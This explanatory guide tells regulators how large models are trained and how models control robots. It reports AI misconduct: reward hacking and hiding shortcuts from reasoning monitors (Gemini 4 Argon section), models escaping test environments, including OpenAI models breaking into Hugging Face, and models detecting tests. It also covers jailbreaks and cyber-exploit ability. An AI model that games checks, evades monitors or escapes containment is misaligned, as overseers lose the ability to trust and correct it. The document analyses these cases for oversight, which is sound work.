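# How AI researchers should inform regulators about training methods and embodied AI systems

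## Why do regulators need AI researchers, and what do they decide with their help?

A regulator is a public body that writes, applies or enforces binding rules. The best-known regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of large AI models. Product-safety, vehicle and medical-device agencies also regulate AI when it is part of a product they already oversee. Regulators' rules increasingly depend on technical facts, such as how much computation was used to train a model or how a robot's software behaves near a person, and most of the people who know these facts work in companies and universities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage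 with AI research.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate large models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Someone has to decide what information to request and judge whether the answers make sense.

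### What a trained model is

An ordinary computer program consists of instructions that somebody wrote. If a lift's control program keeps the doors shut while the car is moving, an inspector can in principle find the line that does it.

A modern AI model is a very large calculation. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers. Each of many small units multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, applies a simple further operation and passes the outcome to the next layer of units. The last layer produces the answer. Programmers write the code for this calculation, but training sets the parameters. The developer shows the model examples and measures how far its output is from the target, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model produces useful output for inputs that were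 not among its training examples. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

So an inspector can learn from the code how the calculation runs, but very little about what the model will do. The parameters do not help much either, because a model spreads what it has learned across many units. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Techniques for interpreting the internal numbers rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that if nobody can find out why a system turned down a job applicant, it becomes hard to tell whether the applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

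Another difficulty is that a model's training target may only partly match what its developer wants. A developer who wants a helpful assistant, for example, may train the model to predict the next word of a text. Developers add safety training afterwards, but it does not work for every input. Researchers have bypassed it by putting a harmful request into the past tense or by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a large model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A regulator therefore has to rely on evidence about how the developer trained the model and how it behaved in tests, and it needs people who train and test models to interpret that evidence.

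### Embodied AI and its two groups of regulators

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless taxi. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the term is partly a marketing device, since robotics is decades old. But the software has changed. Older industrial robots repeat movements that engineers set up for one task in one place. Developers now pair robots with large models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The EU's legal term for these is "general-purpose AI models". Bengio and colleagues list robot models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA as general-purpose AI, in the same table as the language models behind chatbots.

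One machine can then fall under two sets of rules that developed separately. For a robot that carries supplies around a hospital and takes spoken instructions, the company that trained the model may have to give the AI Office documentation and a risk assessment. The robot's maker is a downstream provider (a company that builds another company's model into its own product) and answers to a product-safety authority, in Europe under the machinery rules. If the robot helped with surgery, medical-device regulators would also be involved. *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a survey by the law firm Freshfields, shows how the arrangement varies by country. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies on bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for vehicles. The United Kingdom leaves AI to each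 sector's existing regulator.

These bodies have different expertise. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which now test materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate a robot that moves freely through homes and shops. They also found it unclear which American body would oversee embodied AI other than vehicles. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the firm supplying the model or platform shapes what a robot can do, while the effects on safety and jobs appear where the robot works. An authority that investigates an injury in a warehouse may have no power over the company whose training choices contributed to it, and the authority that supervises that company may never hear of the injury. Liu's evidence comes mostly from conventional industrial robots, because there is still little data on robots with general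 models, so this is better read as a warning about how responsibility could be split than as a record of accidents.

### Five decisions that depend on technical advice

Regulators must decide whom a rule covers. For large models, the EU does this by counting the arithmetic steps used in training, called floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones, and its provider must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Many robot makers will want to know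 whether they exceed that threshold.

Regulators also need help deciding which details about training data developers should disclose. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats by filtering the training data. For that risk, a regulator would want to know what the developer removed as well as what it kept.

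Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. A rule could easily require testing with a fixed list of forbidden questions, but the past-tense trick described above would defeat it. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so regulators need researchers' advice on which tests to require and how much confidence to place in a pass.

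A regulator may also control when a product can be sold or put into use. The American vehicle agency wrote its safety standards for cars with human drivers, but it has since granted one robotaxi manufacturer an exemption to run vehicles without certain manual controls on public roads. To decide such a request, officials must judge whether the software can safely do what a driver did with those controls, which a conventional crash test does not measure. In Europe, the usual control is a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The AI Act will require this assessment for AI safety components in surgical robots, among other products.

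After an accident, investigators need a record of what the machine sensed and decided, and the law must set how long companies keep it. Perlo and colleagues found that the EU machinery rules require one year and the AI Act at least six months. A company can satisfy both by keeping the record for a year, so their description of the two as contradictory seems too strong. Deciding what the record should contain is harder. A log of motor commands shows how an arm moved, but to run the same model again on the same inputs, an investigator would also need the camera images, the instruction and the exact version of the model. A researcher can explain this to whoever is drafting the requirement.

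### The kinds of rule, and when advice can still change them

Advice on any of these decisions is only useful while the text is open, and that depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it is | Example | When technical advice can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Binding text that a legislature adopts | EU AI Act | Before the vote, then only when the legislature amends it |
| Delegated act | Detailed binding rules that the Commission adopts under a power in an EU law | A change to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | While the Commission is drafting |
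| Technical standard | A specification from a standards body, voluntary in itself | ISO 10218:2025 on industrial robots | While a committee drafts or revises it |
| Guidance | A regulator's published reading of the law, not binding | Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | During consultation, and at each revision |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise that a company makes and can change | A developer's published safety framework | Whenever the company is willing |

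The two compute thresholds sit at different levels of this table, and the lower one is guidance. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10²² FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10²³. Both figures are estimates of the compute typically needed to train a model with at least a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the AI Act's preamble. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so for a model of the same size, the higher estimate implies about ten times as much training data. PPC Land reports that the final guidelines cite eight reference models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

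A technical estimate thus changed the law's working threshold by a factor of ten within months, without a legislative vote. The European Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and drew on experts from its own Joint Research Centre, but its account of the process does not link the change to any particular comment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

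The higher threshold is in the law itself. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) provides for the Commission to amend it by delegated act when technology makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments have three months to object to such an act, and either can extend the period by another three. They can block the act but not reword it, so a researcher who thinks the threshold is wrong has to reach the Commission while it is still drafting. The Commission must also use delegated acts to bring AI requirements into the machinery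 rules by August 2028.

Standards are voluntary, but they carry legal weight. Under EU law, a product is presumed to comply if it meets the relevant harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised. A maker who departs from the standard has to prove compliance some other way. The EU cited delays to the standards for high-risk AI as one reason for amending the AI Act, and the amendment postponed duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

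The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between two rows of the table because companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, which gave outsiders unusually direct influence over the wording. Ordinary company commitments give outsiders no such role. Twelve developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and each decides whose advice to take.

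### Who advises, and what they can see

Staff at the AI laboratories, the companies that train the largest models, know the most about those models. They know what data went into training and what safety problems came up, and they work with internal models more capable than any released to the public. But they also work for the companies that the rules would bind. Bengio and colleagues accept that a developer can have good reasons to keep its training data secret, such as intellectual property and security, but point out that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Even an honest laboratory researcher may not be free to tell regulators what data a model was trained on.

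Academics have no product to defend, but they have far less access to the leading models. They can study published papers, a model's outputs, and the parameters of models that developers release for download. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so they cannot rebuild one to check a company's account of it. Academics also have interests of their own. They care about grants and publications, they may want a company to keep giving them access, and someone who has devised a test may be too eager for regulators to require it.

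Outside evaluators test models that others have built, and the developer largely decides what they can see. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

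The value of more access depends on the question, however. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, its internal access to the model and the number of queries it could make. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off a false response as the model's own. Those two experiments used small purpose-built models. In a third, on lies told by four language models, a first layer of internal access brought most of the benefit. The results suggest that an evaluator should tell a regulator which question it had enough access to answer, not just how much access it had.

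Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest, because the company they examine may pay them or later hire them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends remedies used in financial auditing: public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company.

Government scientists, such as those at the Joint Research Centre, have no commercial stake, but they work for institutions that have their own policies to defend. In principle they can now see a great deal, because the AI Office can demand documents and access to models. Yet 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who steers the AI Act file in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. California's SB 53, a law on large AI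 developers, did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Since August, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and downstream providers, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, whose alerts can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk.

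## What should a regulator be told about how a large model is trained?

The AI Office and its advisers can now ask a developer how it trained a model. Developers build large models in stages, each with its own data and measure of success, so a request for "the training method" will probably get an answer too general to use. An adviser can help by explaining what each stage does to the model and which question would reveal its likely problems. The stages come in roughly the same order at every company, although developers often repeat or combine them.

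### Collecting and filtering the data

A developer first gathers text, mostly web pages, books and program code, and a growing amount of text written by other models. This collection largely determines what the model can learn about. If it contains little Estonian, the model will probably be poor at Estonian. The developer then filters the collection to remove duplicates, spam and material it does not want the model to learn from.

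Nobody can read trillions of words, so developers filter training data with keyword lists and small AI models, which make mistakes. A filter meant to catch recipes for nerve agents may also discard a hospital's advice on treating poisoning, and it can miss a recipe that uses unusual wording. Test questions also circulate online, and if some of them get into the training data, the model may do well on a test because it has memorised the answers.

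Public accounts of data filtering tend to be short. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for a 2025 model, covers data processing in one sentence, which lists removing duplicates, "safety filtering" in line with the company's commitments, and filtering for quality. An official cannot tell from this which subjects the safety filter covered or how much it missed, and should ask the developer what it tried to remove and how it measured what was left.

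### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model sees only the earlier tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

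L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, N for the number of tokens in the text and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token at each position, reversing the sign, and averaging the results over the whole text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.7. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

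The formula has no terms for grammar, chemistry or programming, but the model learns them because they help with prediction. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a worked calculation if it can do the calculation. The result is a "base model" that continues documents. If a user types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if completing an exam paper. Some developers then do mid-training, which uses the same loss on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection.

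The loss favours the likely continuation over the true one, so a model can score well by repeating a common misconception. The model may also memorise passages that occur many times in the data. For a regulator, the main difficulty is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Developers can often forecast this average quite accurately, but they cannot tell from a lower average which abilities have improved. An ability that worries a regulator, such as finding flaws in software, may affect only a tiny part of the average.

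Pretraining usually accounts for most of the compute counted toward the EU's thresholds, but it is more useful to ask what the model could do at the end of this stage, before anyone trained it to refuse requests. Later training often hides an ability without removing it. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its parameters, anyone with some skill and computing power can try to train the refusals away.

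### Fine-tuning on examples

Post-training usually starts with worked examples, each made up of an instruction and a good answer. The developer uses the same loss as in pretraining but computes it only on the answer's tokens. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, yet it turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests.

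The model can also learn patterns that nobody meant to teach. If every example gives a confident answer, even on obscure points the model learned nothing about in pretraining, the model learns to sound confident when it lacks the information to answer. Similarly, if the examples only show refusals of direct requests in plain English, the model may fail to refuse the same request in another form, which may be why the past-tense trick works.

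It therefore matters who or what wrote the examples and what instructions they followed. A regulator can ask to see those instructions, which are probably the clearest record of how the developer wanted the model to behave.

### Reinforcement learning from people's preferences

People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so the developer has the model produce two answers to the same question and asks a person which is better. After many comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model then scores new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the main model's earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to give answers that score well but that people would find absurd.

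This stage makes models more helpful and pleasant to use. But the score reflects which answers people preferred, and people tend to prefer answers that are long, confident or in agreement with them. They also can't reward accuracy they are unable to check. For example, someone with no medical training may choose the more fluent of two answers about drug doses. A regulator should ask who compared the answers and whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

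### Reinforcement learning from automatically checked tasks

In mathematics and programming, software can do the scoring by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or running the model's code against a set of tests. This is much cheaper than paying people, so developers can do a great deal of it, and it has made models far better at tasks with many steps.

Training also teaches some models to get the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

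A scoring program rewards anything it cannot distinguish from success, so a regulator should ask exactly what information the program had at this stage and what it added or deducted points for. An accident at Google shows how much the answers can matter.

### How a penalty made a model's reasoning less informative

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, who can check it for signs of trouble. In the OpenAI research, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model ended the tests early, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

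*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and produced none of Google's released models.

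Google measured open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning by the frequency of hacking-related terms, which fell by 61% over the training run. But the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

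If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, a rough calculation from these figures gives about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. The number that it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80, much less than the drop in the wording.

Reinforcement learning makes the text that led to a good score more likely and the text that led to a bad score less likely. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the tests cover just three inputs and that it will write code for those three alone. If the penalty depends only on the finished solution, writing that sentence doesn't lower the model's score. Once the penalty also depends on the reasoning, it does. The model can avoid this penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking the shortcut and leaving the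 sentence out. Since the shortcut still earns points whenever the checker misses it, leaving the sentence out can score better. This can happen without the model planning to deceive or the developer intending it to.

Google's evidence that the penalty was the cause is reasonably good. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant throughout. The size of the effect is less certain, because one small run is a poor basis for predicting the result of a large one. OpenAI found something similar when it penalised a different model's reasoning. Talk of cheating disappeared, and the cheating itself became less common but continued. Both companies found that the penalty removes evidence of cheating, but their results differ on whether it reduces cheating.

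An inspector could not have discovered this from complete logs of the reasoning alone. The inspector would also have needed to know what the penalty applied to, which a developer might honestly think too minor to report. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator who plans to rely on such logs should find out whether the developer has the same policy and how it checks for accidents.

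Even without a penalty, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. An open mention of cheating is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

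### Distillation from another model

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) so that it learns to imitate them. Distilling an ability costs much less than developing it did, and many companies use distillation to make small, fast versions of their own large models.

The student copies the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills. It may also do well on the kinds of task that the teacher's outputs covered and poorly on others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, but fell far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a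 wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation.

That explanation is only a hypothesis, because a test score cannot show where an ability came from or why it is missing. To learn about distillation, a regulator should ask the developer which other models' outputs it used in training. The answer could settle the matter. Without it, an official may study a developer's list of websites and books closely and still miss the source of much of the model's behaviour. The student's developer also cannot rely on safety tests of the teacher, because the student is a different model with different parameters.

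### Later updates, and what filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers continue to train models after release. They add new examples, run more reinforcement learning or correct a fault that users have reported, sometimes without changing the product's name. A robot maker that trains someone else's model further on recorded movements is also updating it. An update can accidentally undo earlier safety training, since adjusting parameters for one purpose can disturb what they did for another. It can also add abilities that the original safety assessment did not cover. The regulator therefore needs to know which version the developer tested and what has changed since.

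Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, is an update of this kind. The Kimi launch post describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. As Moonshot increased this training, it found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) relays the company's explanation that this ability grew out of security-related material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, without anyone aiming for it.

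Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights, so it could not rely on refusals or on monitoring users. UK AISI and CAISI had also found that K3 helped with exploit development and hacking operations without objection. Moonshot instead removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

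This evidence is useful because it compares versions with and without the filtering, and developers seldom publish such comparisons. The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of the roughly 57-point rise in score that the update would otherwise have produced. The likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code closely and working out why it fails. Moonshot could not have removed those skills without spoiling the product.

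This case is limited evidence about filtering in general, for two reasons. Moonshot started from K3, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer that filtered from the start of pretraining might see a larger effect. The test may also have been too easy to show the full difference, since both versions solved most of the tasks. Filtering seems to have worked better against biological threats, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. This may be because such threats depend more on specialised facts, which a filter can find and remove, than on a general skill.

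Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, so publishing it does not extend what the most capable AI can do in cyberattacks. The company reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%. It also says open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. However, 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. People who have the weights can also try to restore the ability by training on their own security material.

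Regulators can reasonably treat filtering as one safeguard among several, more effective against some dangers than others. The developer of K3.1 Pro could truthfully have said that it removed cyberattack material, but an official could easily have taken this to mean that the model was poor at hacking. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. The request is modest, but training two versions of a very large model is expensive, so a developer might reasonably offer the comparison on a smaller one.

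### What a training description cannot show

A full description of training gives a regulator the data, the scoring rules and the order of events, but not the abilities and habits that result. Moonshot knew exactly how it had trained its model but still had to test it to find out how well it could hack. Google's penalty had a clear purpose, but the company had to examine the model's solutions to learn that they had become worse.

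A description of how a model was trained is not enough to predict how it will behave, partly because no theory yet predicts which skills a given recipe will produce. Quite different behaviours can also earn the same score. The training algorithm can't distinguish a model that solves a problem from one that fools the checker, and the description of the algorithm is the same for both. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both companies had used reinforcement learning for their earlier models too, so an official who knew only the name of the method could not have told which models cheated more.

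Regulators therefore need tests as well as descriptions. Google's own safety report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages, of which about one covers model training as a safeguard and most of the rest cover tests and what Google concluded from them. With open-weight models, there may be little time for outside testing before the weights are released. K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with its weights due by 27 July, and K3.1 Pro had a similar gap of 12 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appears to date from within the K3 gap, so a quick assessment is possible if the institutes have the staff ready.

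Tests also have gaps, because someone must first think of the right one. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because no benchmark for that ability existed yet. Models also often identify a situation as a likely test and may then give the answers the tester expects. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

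A training description is still useful, partly because it helps officials interpret tests. They can discount a score if they know that test questions got into the training data, and give less weight to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning if they know that training penalized that reasoning. A description can also suggest what to test for. Someone who read that Moonshot's reinforcement learning included security tasks would have had good reason to test the model's hacking ability first.

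### Three common misstatements

A large model holds what it learned in its parameters and has no table of documents to look things up in, although officials will often have heard that it stores its training data like a database. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, the text took up about 40 terabytes, 2,000 times the size of the model. Models can still reproduce memorised passages word for word, so concerns about copyright and personal information have a real basis. If a regulator orders a deletion, a company can quickly delete a row from a database, but it has no equally simple way to remove one person's details from a model's parameters. Some products also connect a model to a real database that it searches while answering, and ordinary deletion works for that database.

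In most products, a model's parameters stay the same while people use it, although many people believe it keeps learning from every user. It can refer to earlier parts of a conversation because the software feeds the whole conversation in again each time, and "memory" features mostly work by saving notes and adding them to the input. But many developers do collect conversations and use some of them to train later versions, depending on their terms and the user's settings, so a regulator concerned about privacy should ask what the company keeps and trains on. Fixed parameters help with safety because a test result continues to apply to the version tested, as long as the company does not change the model's instructions, its tools or the filters around it.

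The mistake researchers themselves are most likely to make is to say that a model pursues the objective its developer trained it on. A developer may write that it trained a model "to be honest", and an official may reasonably take this as a description of the model. The objective strongly influences the model's behaviour because it determines which behaviour training strengthens, but Google's penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts and instead reduced mentions of them. An adviser can avoid this mistake by distinguishing what the developer rewarded, which is in the training records, from how the model behaves, which someone has to measure.

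## What should a regulator be told about how a large model controls a robot?

People usually read a chatbot's answer before they act on it. A robot acts straight away, so its arm may already have hit something by the time anyone checks. Regulators therefore need to know what lies between the large model and the motors, as well as how the developer trained the model. A company could use "controlled by AI" to describe a robot whose model only chooses among movements that engineers programmed in advance, or one whose model generates the movements itself.

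### From microphone to motor

Suppose someone says "put the cup on the shelf" to a robot with one arm and a camera. Software turns the sound into text, or into numbers that the large model takes in directly. The camera supplies a stream of images, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. The model must use these inputs to identify the cup and the shelf and work out how to grip the cup. It then outputs a command, such as "move the hand 3 centimetres to the left".

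Once the model has output a command, most robot arms use ordinary code to carry it out. One program calculates the angle each joint needs for the hand to reach its new position. Another program, the motor controller, compares each joint's actual angle with the target and adjusts the motor's current to reduce the difference, often hundreds of times a second or more. Meanwhile, the model receives new images and outputs the next command. This repeats until the cup is on the shelf.

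If the robot drops the cup, the fault could lie at any of these points. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes tests of language models on simulated robots in October 2026. In one, the model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to grip the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. In another, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without that record it succeeded in only two, and in the others it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Good object recognition is therefore weak evidence that a robot will handle the object well.

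### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

A robot is easiest to inspect when its language model chooses from a menu of ready-made skills. To put the cup on a shelf, the model might call "find cup", "grasp", "move to shelf" and "release". Engineers write each skill or train it separately, and they can build in limits such as a maximum speed. An inspector can read the menu and test every skill on it. However, the model can still call safe skills in an unsafe order, for instance by releasing the cup before the arm reaches the shelf. If the model can write code, it may also add new skills to the menu after the inspection.

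A menu also limits what the robot can do. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra chose from predefined motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test. When it used camera images to guide the movements more directly, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. The tests come from Toloka, which sells AI training data, and cover only one robot, so the percentages may not carry over to others. But a gap this large suggests why robot makers might give up the menu, even though inspectors would find that design easiest to check.

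A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly, instead of choosing from a preset list of skills. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that could already handle text and images and trained it further to produce robot actions. The robot could then use some of what the model had learned from the web, such as what a cup looks like, even if nobody had shown the robot that particular cup.

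A vision-language-action model outputs the grip, path and speed together as numbers, which is a drawback for an inspector. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, calls for a time-stamped record of what a robot perceived, what it inferred about its surroundings and what it did. Any robot maker can record camera images and motor commands. But this kind of model may hold the inference only in its internal numbers, which researchers cannot yet read reliably, so makers who use it would find it hard to comply with a rule that required all three.

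Many humanoids pair a slow planning model with a fast control model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The planner breaks the task into steps, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. In the pair described by Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans, estimates its progress and sends instructions in ordinary language to Gemini Robotics 1.5. For the cup, the instructions might be "grasp the handle", "lift" and "place it on the middle shelf". Some humanoids add a layer for balance and posture. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a small network that can convert motion instructions from a vision-language-action model into rapid motor signals.

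Pairing the models helps investigators, because the maker can log the instructions that pass between them. If the logged instruction was "place it on the middle shelf" and the arm hit a lamp, the control model is more likely to be at fault. But each model needs its own evidence, and the results are easy to mix up. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind released a test of whether disguised harmful requests can get past a robot's safety rules, and that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. The announcement was mainly about Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms, so an official reading quickly could credit that model with the result.

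A claim that a language model "can control robots" also means little unless the regulator knows how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained beforehand.

### How a model represents a movement

RT-2 represented movements as tokens, like pieces of text. Each movement consisted of eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one to signal the end of the task. Google divided the range of each continuous number into 256 intervals and assigned a token to each interval. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, an interval is about 0.8 millimetres wide, which is precise enough to pick up a cup. Google could then train the model with the same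 next-token loss that developers use in pretraining. But the model had to generate the tokens one after another, and the largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three movements a second.

Many later models generate a short sequence of movements at once. An early example is π0, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. It uses a method called flow matching to generate 50 movements at a time.

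To see why developers use it, suppose that people showed a robot how to carry a cup past a vase, and half of them went to the left and half to the right. A model trained to minimise its average error would predict a path down the middle and hit the vase. Flow matching instead teaches the model to turn random numbers into one realistic path. In training, the developer takes a recorded sequence of movements a, a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and a value τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

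a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network v receives this mixture, the value τ and the robot's current observations o, meaning its images, instruction and joint positions. It learns to point from the random numbers towards the recorded movements by minimising

‖v(a_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

When the robot is working, the software starts from fresh random numbers and repeatedly moves them a small distance in the direction the network gives. π0 produces a usable sequence of movements after ten steps. One starting set may lead to a path left of the vase and another to a path on the right, but few should lead down the middle. Diffusion, a closely related method, trains a network to remove noise from the movements step by step.

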